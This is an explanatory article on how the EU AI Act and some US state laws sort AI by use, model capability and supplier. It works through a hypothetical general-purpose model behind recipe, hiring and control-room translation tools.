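# Legal categories and exemptions when one general-purpose AI model serves both trivial and critical uses

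## How laws sort AI by use, and what a general-purpose model does to the sorting

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly work by category. Products in listed categories, such as medical devices and hiring tools, carry heavy duties, while other products carry few or none. Exemptions then remove some products from the listed categories. Lawmakers have long regulated drugs, toys and machinery this way, and the method suits products that do one job. But companies put the same general-purpose AI model behind recipe apps, hiring software and control-room tools. People who think about regulation disagree over whether legal duties should attach to each use, to the model itself, or to the company that supplies the model. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, is the most detailed legislation on this question.

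### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained part, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Under *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, models are "essential components of AI systems" but become systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A chatbot built on a model such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini is therefore a system.

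Under Article 3 of the Act, a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different downstream products. This applies whether a company publishes the model's weights for download or keeps them on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API). An API lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its output.

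A general-purpose system is a usable product, such as a chatbot, that is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes. Under *Recital 100*, the label depends on what the system can do once it contains the model, so it can be hard to tell whether a product qualifies. For example, if a developer builds a recipe app by only telling the model to talk about food, the app may still write a cover letter if a user keeps asking.

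The Act assigns duties by role. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A downstream provider builds its own AI system on a model, usually someone else's. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. With hiring software, the laboratory that trained the model is the model's provider, the software firm that sells the tool is a downstream provider, and the employer that screens applicants with it is the deployer. One company can hold several roles. For example, a laboratory that sells a chatbot built on its own model must follow the rules for both models and systems.

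A system's legal status also depends a good deal on its intended purpose, which is defined as the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. This is unproblematic for an exam-scoring program, but the provider of a product that can attempt nearly any task involving text has a lot of freedom in choosing which purpose to specify.

### Why lawmakers use categories and exemptions

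The AI Act places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk systems. The provider of such a system has to run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. These duties cost money, and most AI does not warrant the expense. The European Commission, in its overview *AI Act*, assumes that most AI systems pose "limited to no risk".

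The Commission, the EU's executive, applies the same reasoning within the sensitive fields. In its non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, put out for consultation in May 2026, it explains that only a limited set of uses in fields such as education or employment counts as high-risk, which spares "the majority of AI systems" in those fields an unnecessary burden.

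Exemptions sort AI uses more finely. Article 6(3) of the AI Act, for instance, takes a system out of the high-risk class if it has a listed use but only does a narrow procedural, improving, pattern-checking or preparatory task. The amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts people who use AI for purely personal ends from deployer duties. It exempts free and open-source systems too, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

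Lawmakers also change the boundaries between categories after passing a law. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus. The reasons in its recitals include a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and a definition of "safety component" so unclear that it risked putting systems into the high-risk class without good cause.

Sorting AI by use relies on inferring harm from a product's category. A regulator who knows that a product is a pacemaker knows roughly what happens when it fails, and can decide how strict to be without studying each unit. But a regulator who knows only which general-purpose model a product contains can infer almost nothing about the harm a failure would cause.

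### Four ways to draw a category

Lawmakers draw categories on at least four bases, and the AI Act uses all of them.

Laws most often sort AI by its intended purpose. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, such as marking students' work and assessing creditworthiness, and nearly every entry covers systems "intended to be used" for that purpose. Medical device law works in much the same way. Software counts as a medical device when its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, regardless of the technology it uses.

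Whether an AI system used in critical infrastructure is high-risk can depend on where it is used. Annex III covers safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. In its draft, the European Commission interprets this entry as covering a system only if a member state has formally identified the organisation using it as critical. The same traffic-light software could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another.

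The provider may not know which cities are critical entities, since the draft does not require a critical entity to disclose its status to suppliers. The Commission says that providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that a critical buyer can demand compliance in its contract without giving a reason. That may work for firms that specialise in traffic control, but it seems less likely to work for a firm with thousands of small customers.

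Some categories depend on the customer. Annex III's entries on policing and border control cover systems for use by public authorities or on their behalf, and the Commission explains that the words "on behalf of" are meant to stop authorities from escaping the rules by outsourcing. The customer can also be a reason for lighter rules. Mass-market rules relax controls on products that anyone can buy, and the AI Act excludes systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". That exclusion depends on purpose as well as buyer, so a defence ministry that subscribes to a popular chatbot does not take the chatbot outside the Act for everyone else.

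Capability is the newest basis for sorting AI. The Act uses "systemic risk" for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, those that match or exceed the most advanced ones on the market. Providers of such models have extra duties, and the classification does not depend on what the model is for. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes the Act as regulating systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

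### One model behind three products

Suppose a laboratory sells access to one general-purpose model through a single API, and three software firms build products on it. One makes a recipe app that suggests dinners from what is in the fridge. Another makes a tool that ranks job applicants for employers. The third makes a translation tool for a transport control room, where the dispatchers and bus drivers do not all share a language. Each firm writes its own instructions to the model and designs its own interface, but none changes the weights. The same weights on the laboratory's servers therefore process a list of leftovers, a CV and a driver's message.

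The recipe app falls into no high-risk category and resembles none of the uses listed in Annex III. If it chats with users, they must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. This disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The ranking tool is plainly on the list, which names systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

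The translation tool is also high-risk, at least on the European Commission's draft reading. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists real-time translation between a control centre and drivers among its road-traffic examples, and the tool would count wherever the transport operator is a designated critical entity. This example is less certain than the hiring one because the Commission wrote it before the Omnibus took effect. Under the Omnibus recitals, systems that solely provide user assistance have no safety function. But the amended definition still covers parts whose failure endangers people, and a mistranslated warning to a bus driver might well do so.

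If the model occasionally drops the word "not" when it summarises or translates, the cook gets an odd meal or possibly an allergic reaction, the applicant loses an interview, and the driver turns into a closed road. The two firms with high-risk products would have to look for such errors and manage them, but neither can repair the model's weights. The laboratory can, but it sells a model and has no product in any of the use categories, so any legal duties it has must come from rules that don't depend on those categories.

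### The AI Act's structure and timetable

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels. Nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring, are at the top. High-risk systems come next, and *Article 6* gives two routes into that class. On the product route, the system is a product under EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside assessment, as it does for many medical devices. On the other route, the system has a use listed in one of the eight areas of Annex III. The third level covers systems with transparency duties only, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, and the fourth covers all other systems, which the Act leaves largely unregulated. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, with a basic set of duties and a heavier set for models with systemic risk. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises these models. Since the Omnibus, it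 also supervises, with some exceptions, systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems.

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the chapter on models later, as they worked on the text. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes EU legislators as surprised by its popularity. The law therefore has two sorting schemes, one designed around uses and one added for models that have no particular use.

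Parliament endorsed the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The first bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the model rules from 2 August 2025. Rules for the listed high-risk uses were due on 2 August 2026, but the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers would rely on, and the EU postponed the rules through the Omnibus. The European Parliament briefing dates the Omnibus's adoption to 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal, which is authoritative, records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and signature on 8 July. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. High-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

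A ranking tool put on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. So at the end of 2026, the laboratory in the example has binding duties as a model provider, while the firm that ranks job applicants has no high-risk duties yet.

### Where the law should attach

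Supporters of regulating each use argue that the same model is harmless in a recipe app and consequential in a hiring decision, so the duties belong with whoever puts it to the consequential use. Regulating the model itself, they say, would burden the recipe app for no benefit. Supporters of regulating the model answer that some dangers arise in training, before anyone has chosen a use, and that only the lab that trains the model is in a position to find and fix them. A third group focuses on the supplier. If hospitals, banks and control rooms all depend on one company's API, an outage or a bad update affects all of them at once. Regulators could oversee that company directly, as financial regulators can with a critical third party, a supplier on which many financial firms depend.

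These positions can be combined, and the AI Act already combines the first two. People who hold them disagree over more practical questions. Can a provider keep a chatbot out of the high-risk class by banning its use for hiring in its terms? Can an employer that has never seen the training data meet the duties it has at the end of the supply chain? Is a general chatbot that regularly gives health advice a medical device if its maker denies any medical purpose? Does an exemption meant for mass-market or military customers still make sense for a model sold to both? Which regulator is responsible for a model used in every sector?

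## The case for regulating each use

Supporters of use-based law argue that harm depends on how a model is used. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission describes two tools that compare a CV with a job vacancy. One suggests changes to an applicant's CV that would make an interview more likely. The other scores the applicant against the job description for a recruiter. The Commission classes the recruiter's tool as high-risk but not the applicant's, because the applicant starts and controls her own tool and is the only one who sees the result. Both tools could run on the same model, so no test of that model would show which one deserves stricter rules.

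The Commission is strict about recruitment because hiring is the main way into the labour market, one decision can shape a career, and employers have more power and information than applicants. These reasons apply whether the employer uses the newest general-purpose model or a small program trained only on old hiring records. A rule aimed at powerful models would not cover the small program.

Whoever chooses the use also tends to know most about it. The firm selling a ranking tool knows which jobs it covers, who applies for them and what happens to people with low scores, while the laboratory that trained the model may know none of this. Whether a model is accurate enough also depends on the task. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) points out that random errors in image data are critical for a self-driving car, which has tight margins, and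 much less so for a system that recommends actions to a person. In content moderation, someone has to decide whether it is worse to leave illegal posts up or to take lawful ones down. The paper criticises the AI Act's method, but this point helps the Act's defenders, since a laboratory can't make such choices once for all its customers.

Almost any general-purpose model could end up in a hiring tool, so if that possibility triggered the high-risk duties, nearly every such model would be subject to them, and the developer of a recipe app would face higher prices or have fewer models to choose from. The duties would also be hard to carry out, because a laboratory can't easily design human oversight for a decision when it doesn't know what the decision is or who will make it.

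### Who has argued for it

The Commission built its 2021 proposal for the AI Act on this view. As Kretschmer and colleagues describe it, the proposal banned a few practices, put heavy duties on two groups of high-risk systems, and left other AI to voluntary codes of conduct and general product safety law. It had no separate category for general-purpose AI.

Slovenia made the exclusion explicit during its presidency of the Council. The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2021) circulated for a meeting on 30 November added an Article 52a on general-purpose systems, such as those for translation or speech recognition. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), these systems would fall outside the law unless someone used them in combination with a high-risk application. Under the accompanying recital, they "should not be considered as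 having an intended purpose". If the high-risk class depends on intended purpose, selling a product that has none triggers no duties.

The exclusion lasted about six months. In May 2022 the French presidency proposed deleting it and applying some of the duties to general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). Both texts came before ChatGPT, which made the dispute famous.

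In September 2022 OpenAI made the use-based argument privately, in a seven-page paper on the Act sent to Commission and Council officials. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made the paper public in Time magazine the following June. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of its language model at the time, though it granted that others could put the model's capabilities to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had lobbied along the same lines. According to Time, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), they wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that explicitly set out to apply AI to a high-risk use. All three companies build general-purpose models and would have gained from that division of duties, so their support is weak evidence for the argument, although their interest doesn't disprove it.

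Governments took up the question again at the end of the negotiations. In late November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were refusing to back the Spanish presidency's approach to foundation models, then the usual term for roughly what the Act calls general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported the split days before a negotiating round planned for 6 December. France had not necessarily changed its mind since its earlier text, because it wrote that text as Council presidency, and a presidency's job is to broker compromises. The final Act still included the chapter on models.

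### The product route

Article 6(1) takes its categories from product safety law. It covers products, and safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. Those laws cover products including lifts, toys, medical devices, pressure equipment, gas appliances, cars and aircraft.

The European Commission uses home heating to show that a part can count as a safety component either because of its purpose or because of what could happen if it fails. Software that tunes combustion in a gas appliance is meant to save energy, but it is still a safety component if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Software that plans heating times around a household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold room or a higher bill. A music recommender in a connected toy also meets neither condition.

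The Commission published these examples before the AI Omnibus changed the definition, but the heating examples should remain valid because the definition still covers parts whose failure endangers people. The amended Article 6 also excludes products that need an outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside check if they follow official technical standards. Under the Commission's reading of the condition about outside checks, a manufacturer that does so still has a high-risk system, because the choice affects how it proves compliance, not how dangerous the product is. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk label does not by itself remove this option.

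The EU has gone further towards regulating by sector for machinery, which it moved to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer of industrial robots will then find most of its AI duties in the law it already follows for guards and emergency stops.

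On the product route, a provider can't avoid the class by describing its product modestly, because the failure test depends on what the product does when it goes wrong. Most of the entries on the other route have no such safeguard.

### The list of sensitive uses

The other route, Article 6(2), depends on the list in Annex III. Within each of its eight areas, only the named uses count.

| Area of Annex III | Examples of listed uses |
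|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, water and energy supply |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions; evaluating learning; detecting prohibited behaviour by students |
| Employment | Screening applicants; deciding on promotion and dismissal |
| Essential services and benefits | Assessing benefit claims; scoring creditworthiness; pricing life and health insurance |
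| Law enforcement | Polygraphs; evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping to examine visa and asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges; influencing elections |

The European Commission can amend the list under conditions set in the Act, but the list is exhaustive, so small differences in use can determine whether a system falls within the class. In the Commission's examples, a border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in her passport chip is not a remote identification system, but it becomes one if it also checks her face against a criminal database. A tool that assesses creditworthiness is in the class if it assesses people, but not if it assesses companies from their accounts.

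Software that infers emotions from the rhythm of a person's keystrokes relies on biometric data and can count as emotion recognition, but software that infers them from the words typed does not rely on biometric data. This distinction matters a good deal for language models, because a chatbot that works out from a message that its user is distressed falls outside the biometric entry, however accurate it is. It seems doubtful that the keystroke method is really more intrusive, but a law that lists uses has to draw such lines somewhere.

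Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the high-risk list. The Commission reasons that a reviewer changes neither the software's purpose nor its area of use. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing it removed the others.

### The Article 6(3) filter

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still fall outside the high-risk class if it meets one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). This exception does not apply to systems classified as high-risk through the product route.

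The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), a system that meets none of the four conditions apparently can't be exempted just because its provider shows that it poses little risk. If the system does meet one, the provider needn't also prove that no risk remains.

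A system can qualify for the exemption because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission's example is software that sorts school or university applications by the grade or level the applicant has asked for. It uses information already on the form and does not assess applicants. Software at a border agency may likewise scan visa files, put them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. But it loses the exemption if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because the labels influence the officer who reads the file.

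Software may also refine, but not replace, the result of work that a person has already completed. A checker that flags contradictions in a finished document qualifies. So does a tool that refines human-drafted promotion evaluations and flags possibly biased wording, which is one of the employment examples that Data Protection Report highlights. The changes must not alter anyone's rights or economic position. That limit may be hard to keep with a language model, because a rewrite for clarity can easily make a lukewarm evaluation more favorable.

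Software that checks for patterns is allowed to do more. After officials have assessed who is eligible for a public benefit, it may compare their decisions with earlier ones and flag differences. An official may change a decision as a result, but only after properly reviewing the case and re-examining the evidence as well as the software's output. The software may not propose outcomes for live cases, or derive criteria from old decisions and use them to make a new assessment.

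The remaining condition covers preparatory tasks, which come before the assessment. An official handling a benefits claim might use an AI system to list the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. The Commission would treat this as preparatory, because the list is general information and does not evaluate the claim. If the system added that the claimant probably qualifies, it would be making a specific evaluation and would not meet the condition, even if the official remained free to disagree.

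A system that profiles people is high-risk even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling, as defined in EU data protection law, is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, health or reliability. In the Commission's examples, an audit tool that uses anonymised data to look for bias in past hiring decisions can use the exemption for pattern-checking, but a similar tool that also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics cannot.

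The provider assesses its own system, and nobody else checks the assessment before the product goes on sale. The provider must write down the system's intended purpose, the condition for exemption it relies on and why the system does no profiling, then register the system in an EU database. The European Union cut some of the required information in the Omnibus but kept registration, which it called crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Authorities can demand the written assessment, order a provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine providers that misclassified their systems to avoid those rules.

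A company selling software that schedules job interviews has to register it, even though it is little more than a calendar, because recruitment is a listed area and the company is relying on an exemption. A company whose product has no listed purpose registers nothing, even if some customers use the product to choose staff. The database will therefore show regulators which companies have considered the exemption, but not which ones never considered whether they needed it.

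### Two hiring tools put to the test

Under these steps, the tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Its purpose is to evaluate candidates, a use listed in Annex III, and none of the exemptions applies. Assigning scores is not a narrow procedural task. No person has completed an assessment that the tool could improve or check against a pattern, and a ranking is far too specific to be mere preparation. The tool also profiles applicants, because it processes their personal data to predict how well they would do the job. Profiling would make it high-risk even if an exemption applied.

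A hiring tool is high-risk if it appreciably influences the process, even when recruiters make the final choice. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that produces lists such as "top 5 candidates" for recruiters, who can override them. The Commission classifies this tool as high-risk because its scores are a main input to the decision.

A recruitment tool that only sorts documents can fall outside the high-risk category. The Commission gives the example of a tool that recognises the information in CVs, organises it and puts it into an internal database that recruiters can search. The tool is still used for recruitment, but its task is limited and has no material effect on who is chosen, so the filter applies. (The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. Elsewhere it accepts that both can apply to the same tool.) The provider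 must still document its reasoning and register the tool.

The method works well for these two products, which run on similar technology. It separates them for reasons that most applicants would recognise as fair. But another of the Commission's examples, which it classifies as high-risk, closely resembles the document sorter. It is a recruitment agency's tool that searches online profiles and the agency's own CV database using criteria that recruiters type in, then returns a shortlist. A searchable database is easy to distinguish from a tool that returns a shortlist when the search box accepts only keywords. If a general-purpose model handles the searches, a recruiter can ask the database for "the five strongest nurses" and may well get a shortlist.

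Job descriptions raise the same difficulty. The Commission exempts a system that turns a recruiter's chosen tasks and qualifications into a job description. It treats the system as high-risk if it comes up with the qualifications itself from a rough outline of the job, since those requirements affect who gets hired. The same general-purpose model can do either, depending on how much detail the recruiter provides.

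### Sorting by purpose when there is no fixed purpose

The main objection to use-based law, which follows from these cases, is that a law can't classify a system by its purpose if the system has no fixed purpose. The Slovenian presidency accepted this premise in 2021 and concluded that the law should not cover general-purpose systems. A few months later, the French presidency started from much the same description of the technology but concluded that the law should cover them, so even an accurate description does not settle which presidency was right.

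Kretschmer and colleagues trace the problem to product safety law, which starts from a harm and works backward to measures that would prevent it. This is manageable for a gas boiler, which can go wrong in a limited number of ways, but a versatile technology has a vast range of potentially harmful outputs, each with several possible causes. Writing in November 2023, before the final text of the Act, they propose relying mainly on liability rather than on a stricter rule for models. They would divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to where the source of the harm lies.

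Supporters of use-based law can fairly reply that the Act's high-risk rules classify systems rather than models, and that by the time a system affects anybody, someone has given it a purpose. A firm that sells a ranking tool states the purpose in its brochure. An employer who pastes forty CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five also has a purpose, and the law can regulate what the employer did. Data Protection Report warns companies that using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can legally make them its provider, with all of a provider's duties. On this view, a missing purpose is a problem only for people who want to classify the technology before someone has given it one.

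The reply is convincing for products built for a specific task, but weaker for a chatbot released to millions of people for no particular task. The employer with forty CVs has probably never heard of Annex III, has registered nothing and cannot produce technical documentation for someone else's product. An authority could punish the employer, but it would have no hiring product to inspect and no obvious way of discovering the use. Much then depends on whether the provider must treat hiring as one of the chatbot's purposes.

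Classification also requires lengthy guidance, even for simpler products. The European Commission's draft chapter on Annex III alone is nearly 150 pages long, and most of it covers individual uses. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). A large company can pay lawyers to work through the examples, but a small firm that has added a language model to its recruitment database has to decide for itself whether its search box finds candidates or ranks them, and the answer may change when the laboratory updates the model.

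## The case for regulating the model

Supporters of regulating the model argue that the laboratory that makes it is better placed to find faults than the firms that build on it. The laboratory can compare a new version with the old one, while a firm that built a recruitment database on the model sees only that some searches now return different candidates. When a shared model drops the word "not", the firms that use it for recipes, hiring and translation each have to discover the fault separately. If the law required the laboratory to look for such faults before release, one repair would reach all three products.

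Their other argument applies even to models without faults. A model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus, or break into a power company's network, is dangerous because it works well. No provider would name either as a product's intended purpose, so a list of purposes is of little use. People who worry about such models want duties to apply as soon as a model has the capability, whatever purpose its provider has declared.

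The worry about inherited faults leads to laws requiring checks on data, accuracy and bias in every widely used model, while the worry about dangerous capabilities leads to laws requiring rigorous testing of the few strongest ones. The European Parliament asked for a good deal of both in 2023, but the final AI Act contains much more capability testing than checks for inherited faults.

### The 2023 campaign and the Parliament's text

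In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, released *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, a policy brief arguing that the AI Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) pointed out that developers can adapt one model to screen résumés, assess creditworthiness or write poetry, and that the model's flaws carry over to each use. Their examples included hate speech, narrow or biased worldviews absorbed from the training data, and memorised private details such as phone numbers and medical documents. In their view these harms "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself", because the firms downstream, which tend to be smaller, usually can't see the training data or the gaps in the developer's tests. A law that applied only from the application stage onward would let large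 developers profit from downstream products without being responsible for them.

Gebru and colleagues also warned that there was no agreed way to evaluate such models, and that a facial recognition model can score well overall while doing much worse on minorities. This is a difficulty for their own proposal, which needs evaluations to be more than paperwork. They wanted wide consultation on the methods and feared that lawmakers would settle for a checkbox exercise.

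The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 institutional and individual signatories besides the lead authors. They included Meredith Whittaker of AI Now and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who are known for criticizing the industry's current conduct and claims, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risks. People who disagree on most other questions about AI thus supported placing duties on the developer.

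Days later, 12 members of the European Parliament published an open letter asking for rules to cover powerful general-purpose AI as well as the tools already classed as high-risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023). The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. It defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Before putting such a model on the market, its provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. The provider would also have had to examine its data sources for bias and register the model in an EU database. These duties had no size threshold and applied to open-source models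 too.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, lobbied for the capability argument. It welcomed the attention to general-purpose AI but thought it too focused on ChatGPT. In its position paper for the final negotiations, *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023), it asked for a law that would also cover systems able to act, for example by creating dangerous chemicals, or to plan over longer periods. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable.

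### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but sets no numerical threshold for either. The Commission supplied a threshold in guidelines of July 2025. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

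The compute test is only indicative, so a model that meets the threshold but can only play chess is still outside the definition because its tasks are too narrow. The guidelines also don't bind the courts. A company that retrains someone else's model heavily enough can itself become a provider.

Providers of all general-purpose models have four duties under Article 53. They must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must give downstream providers the information they need to build on the model. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting copyright owners' decisions to opt their works out of data mining. And they must publish a summary of the content they used for training.

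A laboratory carries out these duties once for each model, and the developer of the recipe app owes none of them, which partly answers the complaint that model rules burden harmless products. But the duties only require documentation, so a provider could meet them all with a properly documented model that is mediocre and biased.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, it presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring this risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the figure in the general-purpose test. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can happen during training.

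A provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it must provide evidence that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII cover the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), the size or quality of the training data, compute, the types of input and output, results on benchmarks, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. Another criterion is impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to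 the model. The number of business users is a better guide to how many firms would suffer if something went wrong than to what the model can do. That concern is closer to the case for regulating suppliers.

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Finally, it must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the provider's restrictions.

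### The Code of Practice and enforcement

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. Most providers look for guidance in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance, and providers that don't follow it must persuade the AI Office by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

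That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Deadlines for reporting incidents vary with severity, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

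The Code also covers a company's internal organisation. Its Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret this commitment and includes a detailed checklist because the commitment's wording needed clarification. Someone who wants to regulate the model would obviously ask who at the laboratory owns a risk, but a regulator of hiring tools would have little reason to.

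The Commission could not enforce the model rules until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

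### Models with published weights

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from two of the four basic duties, which are to document the model for authorities and to give information to downstream providers. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use.

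The exemption never covers a model with systemic risk. A provider also loses it by making money from the model, for instance by charging for access. In the Commission's view, a provider loses it too by using a licence that allows only research or non-commercial use. Many models that their makers advertise as "open" have such a licence.

A laboratory that sells access through an API can watch for misuse, cut off a customer and replace a faulty version overnight, but it can do none of this once it has published the weights. A hiring firm can then download the model and run it on its own machines without the laboratory knowing, so no law can sensibly make the laboratory responsible for monitoring the hiring tool. The laboratory has to meet any legal duties before release, and the exemption removes some of those duties.

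There is a decent defence of exempting open-weight models. A firm that holds the weights can test the model as much as it likes and retrain it to remove a fault, which weakens the claim that only the original developer can repair it. But the firm cannot learn from the weights what data the model was trained on or which unpublished tests the laboratory ran. The Parliament refused to make an exception for these models in its 2023 text. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) observed that the AI Now brief did not discuss the matter separately.

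The full duties apply to open models with systemic risk, but some are hard to perform. A provider can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and it will hear about serious incidents mainly from the news or from users who choose to report them.

### American laws on large developers

Three American states have passed laws that apply to the companies that train the largest models, regardless of how the models are used. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of these laws by the think tank American Enterprise Institute, finds that all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

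| Law | Who has the main duties | Notable duties | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the weights | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
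| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

Under these laws, a developer's duties depend partly on its revenue. A developer that passes the compute threshold but earns less than the revenue threshold has lighter duties. California's legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that SB 53 and RAISE put obligations only on developers. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered companies that rent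 out computing power.

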